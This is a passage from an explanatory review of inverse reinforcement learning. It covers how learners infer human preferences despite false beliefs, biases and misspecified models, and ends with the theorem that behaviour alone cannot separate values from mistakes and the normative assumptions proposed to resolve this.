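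The probability that a driver uses a particular picture is proportional to exp(its worth + her bias towards the objects in it). For every possible picture, the learner calculates how likely her actions would be if she had planned with it. It averages these probabilities, as it averaged over beliefs about the café, and then looks for the biases that make her actions most probable. Banerjee and colleagues assume her reward function is known.

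They tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 short drives per driver, the learner recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but it did worse on biases about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so drivers nearly always attended to parked cars whatever their bias, and their behaviour gave little evidence of it.

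Banerjee and colleagues constructed a case in which IRL can't describe such a driver just as well by assuming that she likes driving on ice. They gave an IRL learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the discount rate and assume any amount of random error. The driver had crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL policy crossed the first but largely avoided the second, and it sometimes failed to reach the goal. Because they chose the scenario to demonstrate this failure, it doesn't show how common the failure is.

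They then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings, and recovered their biases from about 12 minutes of driving each. But the drivers in both tests were programs that simplified the scene in exactly the way the learner assumed, and the method has not yet been tried on human drivers. It also can't yet tell inattention from indifference, because it starts from a known reward function. Merker and colleagues' robot could tell them apart only by asking for new demonstrations.

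### People who are still learning

People can be mistaken about their own tastes too. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what a system can infer from her choices when it sees what she picks but not how much she enjoys it.

The answer depends on what the system may assume about how she learns. One possible assumption is that her average regret per choice falls towards zero, where regret is the reward she loses compared with choosing the best option every time. The system can then do well by predicting that whatever she chose last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that follows this prediction loses at most 1 more in total than she does, however many choices she makes.

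But no method can recover her reward function from this assumption alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using the example of someone who always picks the same option. She has no regret if that option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, or if every option is worth the same. No amount of data can distinguish these cases, so any estimate of her reward function must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them. Knowing the best option is enough to recommend it again, but not to choose among the others when it is unavailable.

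The system can infer more if she follows the Boltzmann formula using reward estimates that become more accurate over time. It counts how often she picks each option and takes logarithms. Suppose a noodle-lover has just moved to the neighbourhood, and lunch at the noodle bar is worth 1 more to her than lunch at the café. With β at 1, she chooses at random for the first 30 days and then goes to the noodle bar 73 per cent of the time. After 100 days, the noodle bar's share of her lunches is about 66 per cent, which gives an estimated difference of 0.67. After 1,000 days, its share is about 72 per cent and the estimate is 0.97. The estimate approaches the true difference because her early random choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

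Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound on the error that shrinks in the same way. It is large when β is small or when she has rarely tried one of the options. The system must know β and the average of the rewards, which her choices don't reveal. In tasks with several states, the guarantee covers Q-values instead of rewards, and the system must know their average in every state, which is the information that couldn't be learned from behaviour in the kitchen. The researchers also admit that the Boltzmann model is demanding for a person with limited abilities, since she would eventually have to estimate every value perfectly to follow it.

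### When beliefs and preferences can be told apart

In the examples so far, the learner was given a short list of possible beliefs or the reward function. Without such help, it may be unable to separate the person's beliefs from her rewards. Suppose she thinks the café is open with probability q, and a meal there is worth v to her. Going there is then worth qv − 1. If she values the meal at 3 and thinks there is a one in three chance that the café is open, she will act exactly like someone who values the meal at 1 and is sure it is open. As long as her belief doesn't change, watching her for longer reveals only the product qv.

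Rawat and Rust show how general the problem is by counting unknowns. The learner in the kitchen example already had more unknown rewards than observed numbers. If the owner's discount rate and beliefs are also unknown, that adds one unknown for the discount rate and four for how likely she thinks a tidy kitchen is tomorrow, one for each combination of today's state and action.

Most researchers avoid having to infer beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions, without building a model of the world, implicitly make the same assumption. This assumption can distort the result. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists study competition between firms, describes an analysis that found significant evidence of biased beliefs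 at Burger King. When the researchers assumed unbiased beliefs instead, they substantially underestimated how much competition mattered.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, whom Axel Anderson and colleagues studied in 2025. Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Her choices of where to serve then reveal how she thinks each direction affects her chances, provided the researchers also restrict the form those beliefs can take. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the servers played suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. A learner that assumed the beliefs were correct would have had to attribute the choices to some other motive, such as a preference for serving wide.

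Preferences can also be easier to infer when decisions are more uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show this in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* for single choices between two options whose outcomes the person can't be sure of. They also show that her preferences can be identified exactly even if she doesn't decide optimally. Carrying an umbrella illustrates why uncertainty helps. If forecasts always gave a 0 or 100 per cent chance of rain, every sensible person would carry an umbrella on the same days. With forecasts in between, people differ. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30 per cent must think that getting soaked is about 2.3 times as bad (0.7/0.3) as carrying an umbrella for nothing. This calculation requires knowing what probability she has in mind. If she distrusts the forecast and reads 30 per cent as 50, she minds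 the two outcomes equally.

Economists have looked for weaker assumptions to replace rational expectations. According to the survey of competition between firms, Yonghong An, Yingyao Hu and Ruli Xiao showed in 2021 that a person's beliefs can be recovered in tasks with a deadline if her rewards and the transition probabilities stay the same as the deadline approaches. For tasks without a deadline, they had to assume that she has correct beliefs about at least one feature of the situation.

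*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) models people who decide how much costly information to acquire before choosing. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher can recover the cost of information and one part of a person's utility function without knowing the person's initial beliefs, which may be wrong. If the researcher can also recover the other part, those beliefs follow, but without already knowing them, the researcher can work out only some features of that part.

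## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

A learner that allows for a person's false beliefs can still be wrong about how she plans, how she weighs the future or what kinds of mistake she makes. Its model is misspecified if the possibilities it considers don't include how her preferences actually lead to her behaviour. Nobody has an exact model of human behaviour, so the practical question is how far a given flaw distorts the inferred preferences.

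### A task left until the last day

In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1, or waits. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The learner knows the utility of −1 and has to infer R.

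They ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two models of her. The first assumes that she plans optimally, apart from random errors of unknown size. An optimal planner would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only lowers the reward. After she has waited six days, inference with this model gives a very high probability that R is smaller than the cost of the work, so that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she does it, the favoured explanation becomes that she has been acting largely at random, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it started.

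The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward or cost t days away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of what it would count for today. The learner has to infer both k and whether Alice discounts this way at all, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay because it is steepest at the start. With ordinary discounting, putting off a plan by a day multiplies its whole value by γ, so any plan worth carrying out is worth most if Alice starts now. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, k is 1, R is 2.5 and the reward arrives a day after the work. Working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33. Each morning she prefers to work tomorrow, and she doesn't foresee that she will want to put it off again. On the last day the alternative is no reward, so she works.

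### Good predictions from a wrong model

A misspecified model can predict behaviour almost perfectly. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring tasks to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of her 100 actions. A model that has her goal right but wrongly predicts that she will rest on two of the days gets 98. Choosing between the two by accuracy would favour the wrong account of what she wants. That account would fail badly if a short cut to the goal appeared, because it predicts that she would carry on with the boring tasks.

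The details of her work might reveal the goal, since someone studying for an exam, for example, reads the chapters it covers. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point to a case from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted the next word better than tree-based models. Getting the underlying structure right helped only in uncommon cases.

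The available data make long plans harder to see. Internet companies have far more short records of many people than long records of one person, and even the long records have gaps. A log may show a student reading course notes most days but not the exam she passes and the internship she gets as a result.

The learner can also be wrong about which events express a preference. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in video may count the blow as a choice. A learner that does not model forgetting might infer that a person who keeps resetting her password intends to keep resetting it.

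### When a wrong model is good enough

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which flaws in a model are harmless. Write R* for the person's true reward function, g for the process that turns it into behaviour, and f for the process the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_h for which

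f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if every such R_h is acceptable. Skalse and Abate's weaker standard of acceptability requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies, while their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can account for any behaviour g produces, and that the rewards inferred using f are acceptable when f is correct.

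To see the difference between the standards, suppose a sandwich bar opens near the office from the restaurant example. After subtracting the walk, noodles are worth 3 to the person, the café 2 and sandwiches 0. She goes to her favourite on 80 per cent of days and to each of the others on 10 per cent, however much she prefers one to another. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 infers that noodles are worth 2.08 more than either alternative (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.1) and that the alternatives are equally good. It meets the weaker standard because it has found her favourite. But if the noodle bar closes, its estimates give no basis for choosing the café over the sandwich bar, although the café is worth 2 more to her.

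Skalse and Abate's results for the three common models are:

| Model the learner assumes | Finds the right optimal policies | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Only if the model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | If she sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under conditions that are hard to state simply | Only if nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong |

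An error in β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not how policies rank. The Boltzmann model can also find the optimal policies when people's mistakes follow a quite different formula, provided the best action is still the most common one. Alice doesn't meet that condition, because her most likely action is the wrong one on eight of the nine days.

### Slightly wrong discount rates and dynamics

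None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount rate or in the dynamics. The reason is potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour unaffected only if the discount rate is right. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. A learner that assumes a discount rate γ of 0.9 can add 180 to the reward for entering the shop and subtract 200 from the reward for leaving one step later without changing its predictions, because 0.9 × 200 is 180. If γ is really 0.89, the later penalty counts for only 178, so the changes make the shop more attractive by 2. A reward function that fits the person's behaviour at the assumed rate can therefore rank the two routes in the wrong order at the true rate.

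Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics work similarly. Suppose the learner thinks a lifting bridge on a road is equally likely to be up or down. It can add 100 to the reward for finding the bridge down and subtract 100 from the reward for finding it up without changing the average reward it calculates for taking the road. If the bridge is really down 51 per cent of the time, these changes raise the actual average by 2.

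In 2023 Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) tested this idea. The test required a way to measure how different two reward functions are. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces a large difference without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 differ only slightly but lead to opposite actions.

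To remove differences that don't matter, their measure replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping or by redistributing reward among next states. It then scales both replacements to length 1 and halves the distance between them. A result of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and most pairs of functions are close to 0.5. In the example with three lunches, the distance between the person's values and the inferred ones is 0.35. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function loses little by the standard of the other, while a large one means that some policy change that is an improvement by one function would lose a lot by the other.

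Skalse and Abate show that, by this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the dynamics removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Small errors in the observed behaviour are worse, because they remove any guarantee of a distance below 1 for the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. With β at 1, someone who gains 0.01 by choosing noodles picks them 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who loses 0.01 picks them 49.75 per cent of the time, so a slight miscount would reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can add large terms to the reward that don't affect behaviour.

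These are worst cases, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The shop example needed rewards of around 200 to produce a difference of 2, and a learner that expected modest rewards wouldn't infer ones that large. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

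### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters and measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. They measure the flaw in the model of the person by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

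They also found a worst case for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recordings, there is a possible driver whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, but for whom the learner's error is more than half the largest possible. This driver has to be contrived to depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions. For example, she might favour turning the wheel by 3.2 degrees and be much less likely to turn it by 3.1 or 3.3.

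Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

expected error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the situations the person actually gets into, and c is larger when her choices respond more sharply to her rewards. Improving the model of the person then improves the guarantee for the inferred reward. They also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate or the dynamics.

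Their experiments support this. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, the landing game from the previous section, other simulated people misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to play. Small flaws in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward in each case. The researchers also recorded ten people playing, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved as its model of a player moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played.

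Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and that they leave log-concavity largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. Their tests also made the learner's task easier by leaving only one unknown number to find, such as the position of the landing pad, which doesn't give the reward function enough freedom for potential shaping.

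In the kitchen example, a learner given the correct reward of −1 for cleaning, but a discount rate γ of 0.89 instead of 0.9, estimates the value of a tidy day at 2.02 instead of 2. If the learner can assign any reward to each state and action, a small error in γ may cause a large error in the rewards it infers. The guaranteed bound can also be much larger than the actual divergence. Here, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 7.3 on the divergence caused by the wrong discount rate, while the actual divergence is about 0.00004.

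### When mistakes are more informative than good choices

A learner can make better inferences from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one if it knows which kind of irrationality the demonstrator has. Chan, Critch and Dragan showed this in 2021, according to Hong and colleagues.

For example, if Alice planned optimally, she would do her task on the first day whenever R was above 1, so a learner couldn't tell a reward of 2.5 from one of 25. If she discounts hyperbolically with k at 1, she does it on the first day only if R is above 3. Between 2 and 3 she leaves it until the last day, and below 2 she never does it. If she does it on the last day, a learner that knows k can infer that R is between 2 and 3, which optimal behaviour would not reveal. A learner that assumed optimal planning would conclude from the same delay, for most of the nine days, that she didn't want the reward.

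Even a correct model of how she discounts may not be enough in more complicated tasks. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for people who discount hyperbolically, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. By contrast, Steinhardt and Evans's learner already knew the structure of the task and had to infer only one unknown reward.

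### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to add known biases to the list of possibilities, as Steinhardt and Evans did with hyperbolic discounting. Many biases fit naturally into the equation for Q-values. For example, a person who thinks too little about the future has a low γ, and one who overestimates her control believes the outcomes of her actions are more certain than they are. But the designer has to think of each bias in advance, and every addition gives the learner another way to explain the same behaviour.

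In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn people's biases from data, using demonstrations on many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Part of the difficulty is one of principle, since behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of it comes from a person's values and how much from her biases.

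People often repeat the same mistake, but the ordinary Boltzmann model treats each decision as an independent draw. Under that model, a noodle-lover who goes to the café on 27 per cent of days would go there ten days running about twice in a million attempts. In 2022 Laidlaw and Dragan proposed another approach, which accounts for systematic errors by using a distribution over whole policies. If the noodle-lover has settled on a policy of always going to the café, every visit follows from that policy, and the learner needn't treat ten visits as ten separate pieces of evidence about her tastes.

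*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) extends adversarial IRL so that a person's foresight can vary from moment to moment. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future, but psychologists have found that people look only a limited distance ahead, and less far under time pressure. The method infers one reward function and trains several policies on it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for any later rewards. The method then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

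The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often the person took the action that each method rated most likely, in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
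| Depth varies within an episode | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth within an episode predicted people's actions better than any other method that learned a reward, although copying their actions directly did better still. The effect on the inferred preferences was much smaller. The new method's rewards correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from standard adversarial IRL, close to the agreement between repeated runs of either method. The researchers had no record of what the participants really wanted, so they couldn't tell whether the new rewards were more accurate.

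The inferred depths may reflect participants' traits. On the motorway, people who described themselves as more impulsive changed their depth of foresight more when a car was close in front, but that measure was only weakly reproducible when the researchers repeated the training. On the road crossing, the inferred depth varied less for more anxious people, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for people's scores.

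### What more data can and can't fix

More observations reduce the errors from small samples and help the learner choose among explanations that predict different behaviour. Given twenty tasks, Alice would leave most undone if she didn't care about them, but would keep finishing on the last day if she were a procrastinator. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting would soon tell these two explanations apart.

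When the learner's list of explanations leaves out the right one, as it left out the friend who works at the noodle bar, more data make the learner more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a learner correctly puts the kitchen owner's dislike of cleaning at 1, but assumes that she values tomorrow half as much as today, when she really values it nine tenths as much. If she cleans on 69 per cent of evenings, the learner infers that a tidy day is worth 3.6 to her, when it is worth 2. The standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.43 after 100 evenings to about 0.04 after 10,000, but the estimate stays at 3.6.

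A different kind of observation can sometimes expose the mistake, such as what someone does when a short cut appears during her 99 days of boring tasks. But Steinhardt and Evans argue that even highly varied observations won't always do so. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. People who know him may still conclude that he is addicted and doesn't value smoking, but they rely on their knowledge of addiction as well as his behaviour.

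## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Paul Christiano (2015) argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that a learner that knows nothing about addiction couldn't work out whether Bob the smoker values smoking, however much it observed.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano sets aside practical limits by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. For Bob, the table shows how he would respond to any offer of a cigarette, warning from a doctor or treatment. The learner only has to find a reasonable account of roughly what he wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because a real learner would have far less information, and he considers it wide open.

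A learner with a complete table of Bob's choices can predict him perfectly, but a system that acts on those predictions will keep buying cigarettes, as Bob does. To do better than Bob, the system needs a model of his mistakes, which determines which of his choices to keep and which to correct. Machine learning normally picks the model that predicts best, but that test can't decide between two quite different models that both reproduce the table exactly: in one, Bob values smoking and chooses well, and in the other, he values his health and is addicted. Since the table is already complete, no further observation could favour either model.

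A fast machine limited to imitating Bob could still act on what he would do after a year of careful reflection, instead of on his habits, because the table includes that too. But the table also includes what he would do after a year with tobacco salesmen, and somebody has to decide which of the two the machine should follow.

Christiano doubts that writing down the model of mistakes by hand would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from a tangle of evolved processes, and he suspects that the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what we want the learner to find.

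### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They define a planner p as a map from reward functions to policies. It contains all of a person's rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function R together explain a policy π if

p(R) = π

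In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows both the policy and the environment perfectly. Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

The kitchen's owner, who cleans every evening, shows what this allows.

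| Planner | Reward function | Why she cleans |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest total reward | 2 for a tidy day, −1 for cleaning | Cleaning is worth 0.8 more than leaving |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest total reward | −2 for a tidy day, 1 for cleaning | Cleaning is worth 0.8 less than leaving |
| Indifferent: cleans whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She would clean in any case |

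All three rows predict her behaviour perfectly. A robot that optimised the first row's reward function would keep the kitchen tidy, one that optimised the second's would keep it messy, and one that optimised the third's would have no reason to do anything.

Observing the owner in new situations helped distinguish the tidiness reward from the cleaning reward, but it doesn't help distinguish the rational owner from the anti-rational one. If the owner stops cooking, both would clean a messy kitchen once and then stop, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R in every environment.

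A system that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee a small loss. Suppose a robot has to choose between two dishes for someone, and each could have any reward from −1 to 1. The wrong dish can give 2 less reward than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy does better. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy a system follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

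### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The explanation that an owner hates tidiness and always does the opposite of what she wants seems absurd. Scientists usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, so Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether that would rule out this one. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

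Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits her behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become a program for the indifferent owner, whose rewards are all zero and whose planner follows the policy regardless of reward. A different short addition produces the earlier reward function that rewards whatever she does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both explanations are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be, yet neither contains any information about what she wants. The anti-rational owner comes from adding one minus sign in front of the true reward function and another inside the true planner, which makes the program only slightly longer and leaves the policy the same.

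How short these additions are depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes all the lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the one-character program "0", and a preference for simplicity would then select it. Mindermann and Armstrong rule out such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the additions above are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

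Even small differences in the length of explanations can matter to a Bayesian learner. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, one that is 10 bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. In a language where "take the largest" is a shorter instruction than "take the smallest", the learner might well favour the explanation that the owner is rational over the one that she is anti-rational. That preference might reverse in a language where "take the smallest" is shorter, and her behaviour gives the learner no reason to choose one language over the other.

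Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the empty ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour and haven't found one.

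This is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest description of a complicated policy, and it might be if people's brains really do pursue wants with a biased planner. The learner would then rank the true explanation first, though its lead over the reversed one would again depend on the language used to write the explanations.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result much. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* notes in an appendix that the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The planner that collects a reward for following the policy is slower, because it has to check every available action. For this slower planner, the result needs the extra assumption that planners have access to the program that computes a reward, not just its output.

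A system that optimises an inferred reward function discards the planner that was inferred with it, so if the explanation of behaviour is divided wrongly between the two, the system optimises the wrong reward function. A physicist can also move complexity between the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe, but any division that predicts well is enough for a physicist who only wants predictions.

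### Tasks where the reward is known

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want, or what counts as acting rationally, that observation can't supply. They call these normative assumptions. People evidently have them, since they constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and they often agree. Proposals for getting around the theorem differ mainly in which assumption they add and how openly they state it.

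One approach is to observe people first in tasks whose rewards the designer knows, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation and some misjudged risks. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the researchers measured how much of the possible reward a system would obtain by optimising the inferred reward function.

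| How the learner gets its planner | Share of possible reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Christiano's point about accuracy. When the demonstrator was optimal, the learner that started from scratch predicted its actions in new grid worlds 72.4 per cent of the time, better than any other method, yet it had learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's preferences. The learner that started from an optimal planner predicted the actions 63.6 per cent of the time.

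As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the two methods that worked each relied on a normative assumption. One assumes that the designer knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, and the other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Both also assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. A learner could work out how Bob plans by watching him play a game for prizes, but that would be a poor guide to how he decides about cigarettes.

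### Assumptions about when people are rational

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. With this theory, called resource rationality, the learner can predict which mistakes to expect and rule out the anti-rational owner. It can also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. If Bob thinks all weekend about his cigarettes and throws them away, then lights one absent-mindedly on Monday, the learner would treat throwing them away as better evidence of what he values.

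That rule is itself a normative assumption, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend it partly on normative grounds, as a way of making sense of people as rational while leaving room for error. The rule works well for many lapses, but if Bob has thought hard about the treatment and still refuses it, the rule implies that he values smoking. The learner also has to know how much effort thinking takes him. If nothing limits what it can assume about that effort, it can treat any lapse as either a mistake or a preference. Mindermann and Armstrong considered a related idea, that biases which look irrational now were optimal in the environments where people evolved. They objected that it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals match what evolution selected for.

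### What people say about themselves

The theorem still applies if Bob says he wishes he had never started, because speaking is behaviour too. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, notes that one of the simplest explanations of everything a person does and says is that he always acts rationally and his words are just more actions, like a dishonest politician's speech. To treat Bob's regret as evidence, the learner has to assume that he means it and that it represents him better than his craving does.

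In the comments on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of in others. For instance, people seem to discount the future more in their actions than in their judgements, so a difference between the two may reveal a bias. Martin accepted that the learner would still need some labelled examples of biases, though perhaps fewer. The learner would also need a reason to trust approval, since Bob might say he approves of quitting because it is the respectable thing to say.

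People's statements about their values also change for trivial reasons. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which people's answers depended on the order of the questions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that learning from stated comparisons requires a model of how people make them, and that a poor model can lead to a poor reward function. They studied whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model better. This could make the model more accurate, but the researchers would still have chosen the model.

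Armstrong has also proposed a way to combine a person's many judgements. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the learner would collect simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each with the mental model the person was using at the time. It would sort them by level and combine them from the top down into one utility function. Bob's wish to stop wanting cigarettes would presumably rank above his wish for a cigarette. The ranking is the normative assumption here, and anyone can inspect it and object to it.

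### Evidence from inside the brain

The theorem assumes that the learner sees only behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could help. Mindermann and Armstrong give an example in an appendix to the *Occam's razor* paper. A poker player with a very strong hand calls, although her opponent is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably beat her. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

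A poker player's decision procedure would show whether she wants to win or lose. If she wants to win, she might estimate her chance of winning from her cards and call if it is above a half. If she wants to lose, she might estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and call if it is below a half. But the learner can tell these procedures apart only if it knows which quantity represents her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain the way a programmer can label the variables in a computer program.

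De Font-Reaulx is more hopeful, arguing that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the view that brains compute expected values in a common currency. He distinguishes reward, the basic evaluation of an experience, from value, which also counts what the person expects to follow from it. If he is right, the brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, and evidence about them could rule out the reversed explanation. But someone would still have to decide whether a signal that rises when Bob inhales measures what he wants or how addicted he is.

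### What language models already know

Written text contains knowledge about addiction and about human life generally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models have learned from text roughly what evaluative words such as "helpful" mean, and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of how people decide.

Armstrong considered when this kind of approach would work. A programmer labels a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias". In his optimistic scenario, the learner can work out from these what people mean by preferences and biases. It can then treat psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels as information about what people want, not just as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled. He argues that anchoring is formally close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias, so a few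 examples may not generalise. The learner then gets the labelled cases right and others wrong, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the examples don't determine the answer.

Language models have improved greatly since 2020, and current ones can readily explain that someone may smoke without valuing it. This favours the optimistic scenario for familiar cases. It is also consistent with the theorem, because if people share normative assumptions, their writing is full of them, and a model trained on that writing can reproduce them.

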